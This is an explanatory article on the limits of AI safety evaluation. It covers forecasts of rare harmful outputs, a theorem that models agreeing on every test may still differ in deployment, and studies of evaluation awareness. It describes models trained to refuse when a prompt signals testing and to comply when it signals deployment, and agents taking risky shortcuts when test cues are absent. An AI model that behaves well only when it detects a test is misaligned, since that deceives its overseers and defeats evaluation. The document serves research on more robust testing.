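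A test that distinguishes the two possibilities well needs far fewer trials. In Kaur's invented example, an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time on unsafe models and 10 per cent on safe ones, so one failed attack is nine times as probable if the model is safe. A clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts would provide the same amount of evidence if the harm rates were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. But if the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence either way. Mayo's requirement that a test should probably expose a flaw if there is one leads to the same conclusion. Applying this in practice is difficult because evaluators seldom know how often an attack would work on a safe model.

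### Measuring small probabilities directly

Log-probabilities avoid some of these limits. If a model gives a particular harmful sentence a probability of one in a million after some prompt, an evaluator would need about three million samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With access to log-probabilities, the evaluator can compute that probability in one pass through the network.

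Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such measurements to predict failures in larger sets of prompts than they had tested. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. In their main experiments, the behaviour was writing one specified sentence about a dangerous chemical or biological substance. The probability of that exact sentence understates the risk, since a model could give the same information in other words. They also measured the probability of a key word, given the words before it in the sentence. That probability is usually higher, but it applies to users who can write the beginning of the model's answer themselves.

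Their forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ for each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which increases with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, such as 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log(\text{fraction}) = a\psi + b$.
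5. Extend the line to a fraction of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest expected probability by the same factor. Suppose the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 prompts is 10⁻⁶, the highest is 10⁻⁴, and the fitted line passes through both. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

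| Number of prompts | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

Someone who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would have at most a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing the sentence. But the forecast is that a set of a million prompts would include a prompt that produces it about once in 15 attempts.

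The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, under which the logarithm of the fraction falls in a straight line at high scores. They draw an analogy with how training loss falls as models grow, but they don't prove that elicitation probabilities must behave this way.

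### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances and tested two Claude models and their base versions. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

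The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which is much larger than you would expect from those percentages. If 72 per cent of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged more than three. The method was therefore usually within a factor of ten but sometimes wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

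Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a model look less risky than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, and the bell-curve method 72 per cent.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

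Jones and colleagues also forecast this total and found that it could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce the sentence.

They also tested a broader definition of failure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each prompt and counting any answer that contained the key word. The forecasts still worked well, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, though they extended only to 10,000 prompts. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and measured how often a model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do in a realistic task.

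All these forecasts depend on the test prompts and the prompts in use coming from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both sets were drawn from one collection. In practice, the distribution can change as attackers adapt to a model's defences and users find new tasks for it. The ten most dangerous prompts in a test set contain no information about kinds of prompt the set doesn't include.

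### Models that agree on every test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses what tests can establish about a model's behaviour under conditions they don't cover. An evaluation regime, $E$, is a fixed procedure that can produce only a finite set of conversations, $H_E$. An alignment hypothesis, $\theta$, specifies how a model behaves in every conversation, including those the procedure can't produce. For example, one hypothesis might be that a model refuses all dangerous requests, and another that it refuses only those in English.

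Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under $E$ if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. If every test is in English, the two hypotheses about refusals are equivalent, so neither is verifiable. Santos-Grueiro calls this equivalence normative indistinguishability when the hypotheses differ about whether a model meets the intended standards.

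The main theorem has three assumptions:

- the evaluator observes only the conversations in $H_E$
- the model's behaviour may depend on a signal, $Z$, that is correlated with being tested
- there are two hypotheses that agree on all the conversations in $H_E$ and disagree elsewhere

So no test within that regime can distinguish those two hypotheses. If two models give the same probability to every action at every step of every test conversation, then the product of those probabilities is also the same under both models for each conversation, and therefore for every set of results.

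If two models have the same full next-token distributions throughout the tested conversations, neither unlimited sampling nor access to all the logits in those conversations would distinguish them. The earlier results assume equal distributions in every context, so they can't be applied to models that have only agreed on a test.

The theorem rules out only generalising from the tested conditions to all others when nothing besides the test results supports doing so. It doesn't show that any real model behaves differently outside its tests, or that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that tests can reveal failures and measure performance under the conditions they cover.

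A simulation illustrates how large the difference can be. Two agents each cross a grid with deadly lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't.

| Agent | Failures in test layouts | Failures in deployment layouts |
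|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Uses guardrails as a cue | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. Eight failures in 100,000 runs give an upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate of about 0.014 per cent. The second agent's failure rate in deployment was more than 3,000 times that limit. The limit was correct for the test layouts but did not apply to layouts without guardrails.

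### Telling a test from ordinary use

People usually trust a test because they assume its cases are representative of later use. This assumption fails if a model's behaviour depends on features that distinguish tests from later use, such as a standard system prompt or the artificial style of a test question. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness, though it need not involve awareness in the ordinary sense. Researchers have trained models to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, but the problem can also arise without deliberate concealment. For example, a model may have learned to refuse requests that look like those in published safety tests.

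Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. Let $R$ be the condition, test or deployment, with each equally likely, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the amount of information that the context gives about it, in natural-logarithm units. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

where $V$ is the largest possible difference between the two conditions in the probability of any kind of behaviour. If the context gives no information about the condition, $V$ is zero and the test is representative. Suppose it contains one cue that correctly indicates the condition 60 per cent of the time. The information is then 0.020, and $V$ is at most 0.20, so a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of tests could occur in up to 21 per cent of ordinary uses. If the context always reveals the condition, the bound is above 1 and sets no limit.

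The limit is hard to use in practice because $Z$ includes everything in the context. If test questions cover different subjects from ordinary requests, the subject alone can reveal whether a prompt is a test.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) measures how well 11 models can distinguish evaluation texts from deployment texts. Manek took 200 texts of each kind from an existing dataset, asked each model which kind each text was, and separately tested a probe on the model's hidden states. The probe was built from a different set of 203 artificial prompt pairs. The table shows results for five of the models.

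| Model | Probe's AUC | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.507 |

In several models, the hidden states distinguished the texts fairly well while the models' answers were close to chance. An evaluator who relied on the answers would have concluded that the small Llama model couldn't tell tests from deployment.

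The two columns aren't directly comparable. A model biased towards the word "evaluation" could rank the texts well and still answer badly, like the small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic question. The log-probabilities of "evaluation" and "deployment" would be a fairer comparison, but Manek scored only the written answers. The small Llama model also gave a usable answer to only 60 per cent of the texts. Choosing the best layer for each probe on the same 400 texts somewhat inflates the AUC.

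For the smallest Gemma model, the written answers were at least as informative as the probe. The probe's AUC of 0.756 corresponds to an accuracy of about 69 per cent at the best threshold, if the scores for both kinds of text follow bell curves of the same width. The model's answers were 77 per cent accurate. If the model behaved badly whenever it classified a text as deployment, it would behave badly on 54 percentage points more of the deployment texts than of the test texts.

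That is only a possibility, because Manek measured whether models could make the distinction, not whether doing so changed their behaviour. The ability didn't increase steadily with size. It declined across the three Gemma models, and the probe was less accurate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than on smaller ones. No model in the study had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show what today's largest models can do.

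An evaluator can check whether a known cue matters by changing only the words in a request that suggest it is a test, then comparing the model's next-token distributions for the two versions. A large difference would show that the test isn't representative. If the difference is small, that would rule out an effect of that cue on those requests, but the model might still respond to a different cue.

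Another experiment by Santos-Grueiro shows that a model's behaviour can depend on the specific wording of a cue. After further training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote "REFUSE" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "COMPLY" when it announced deployment, with no errors on new requests. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts, the model wrote the correct label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It usually wrote neither label, and it wrote "REFUSE" slightly more often for deployment prompts (501 times) than for evaluation prompts (458 times). An auditor who tried only the reworded prompts would have found no sign of the original switch.

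### Isn't this true of all induction?

A sceptic might reply that every conclusion from a finite sample has this weakness. A chemist who has boiled a thousand samples of water hasn't proved that the next one will boil, and there are always theories that fit those results but make different predictions about the next. Santos-Grueiro accepts that philosophers have long known this problem. The theorem gives the reply some force, since its proof needs only a finite test and two hypotheses that differ outside it, not a model that can recognise tests.

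Scientists normally reduce the uncertainty left by a finite set of tests by sampling at random or varying the conditions, but this is harder in practice when a model can recognise tests. If a restaurant cleans its kitchen only before announced inspections, a hundred announced inspections reveal little more than one, and the inspector has to arrive unannounced to learn more. Likewise, if a model behaves in one particular way whenever its context looks like a test, 10,000 tests with the same recognisable style provide evidence only about that behaviour.

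The hypothesis that a language model behaves differently when tested is also harder to dismiss than a similar hypothesis in chemistry. Chemists can ignore the theory that water boils at a different temperature when nobody is measuring it, because they know of no process that would cause this. But a language model computes its output from the whole context, and Manek's results show that some models can distinguish tests from deployment. So there is a plausible reason why a particular model might behave differently when tested, even if nobody has observed it doing so.

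Someone might still argue that training favours simple solutions, and that behaving the same way everywhere is simpler than behaving differently in tests. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training on about 1,500 examples was enough to produce the model that switched labels. This shows that a model can easily learn such a switch when the examples reward it, but not that it would learn one from examples consistent with both behaviours, which is the case the objection is about.

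Drawing test cases at random from real requests would help most, because the tests would then look like ordinary use. Jones and colleagues suggest using past requests or a small trial release. The rule of three would then give a valid limit for the period and users the sample represents. That limit would no longer be valid if people began to use the model differently. Barez and colleagues point out that it can also fail when a developer updates a model after testing, because the results then describe an earlier version.

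Santos-Grueiro proposes recording hidden states as well. Auditors can do this if they have the model's weights, as the successful teams in the audit described earlier did. A probe might detect that a model represents that it is being tested, and an intervention could show whether this representation affects its behaviour. But hidden states recorded during tests also come from a finite set of contexts, and a part of the network that affects behaviour only in deployment may be inactive in all of them.
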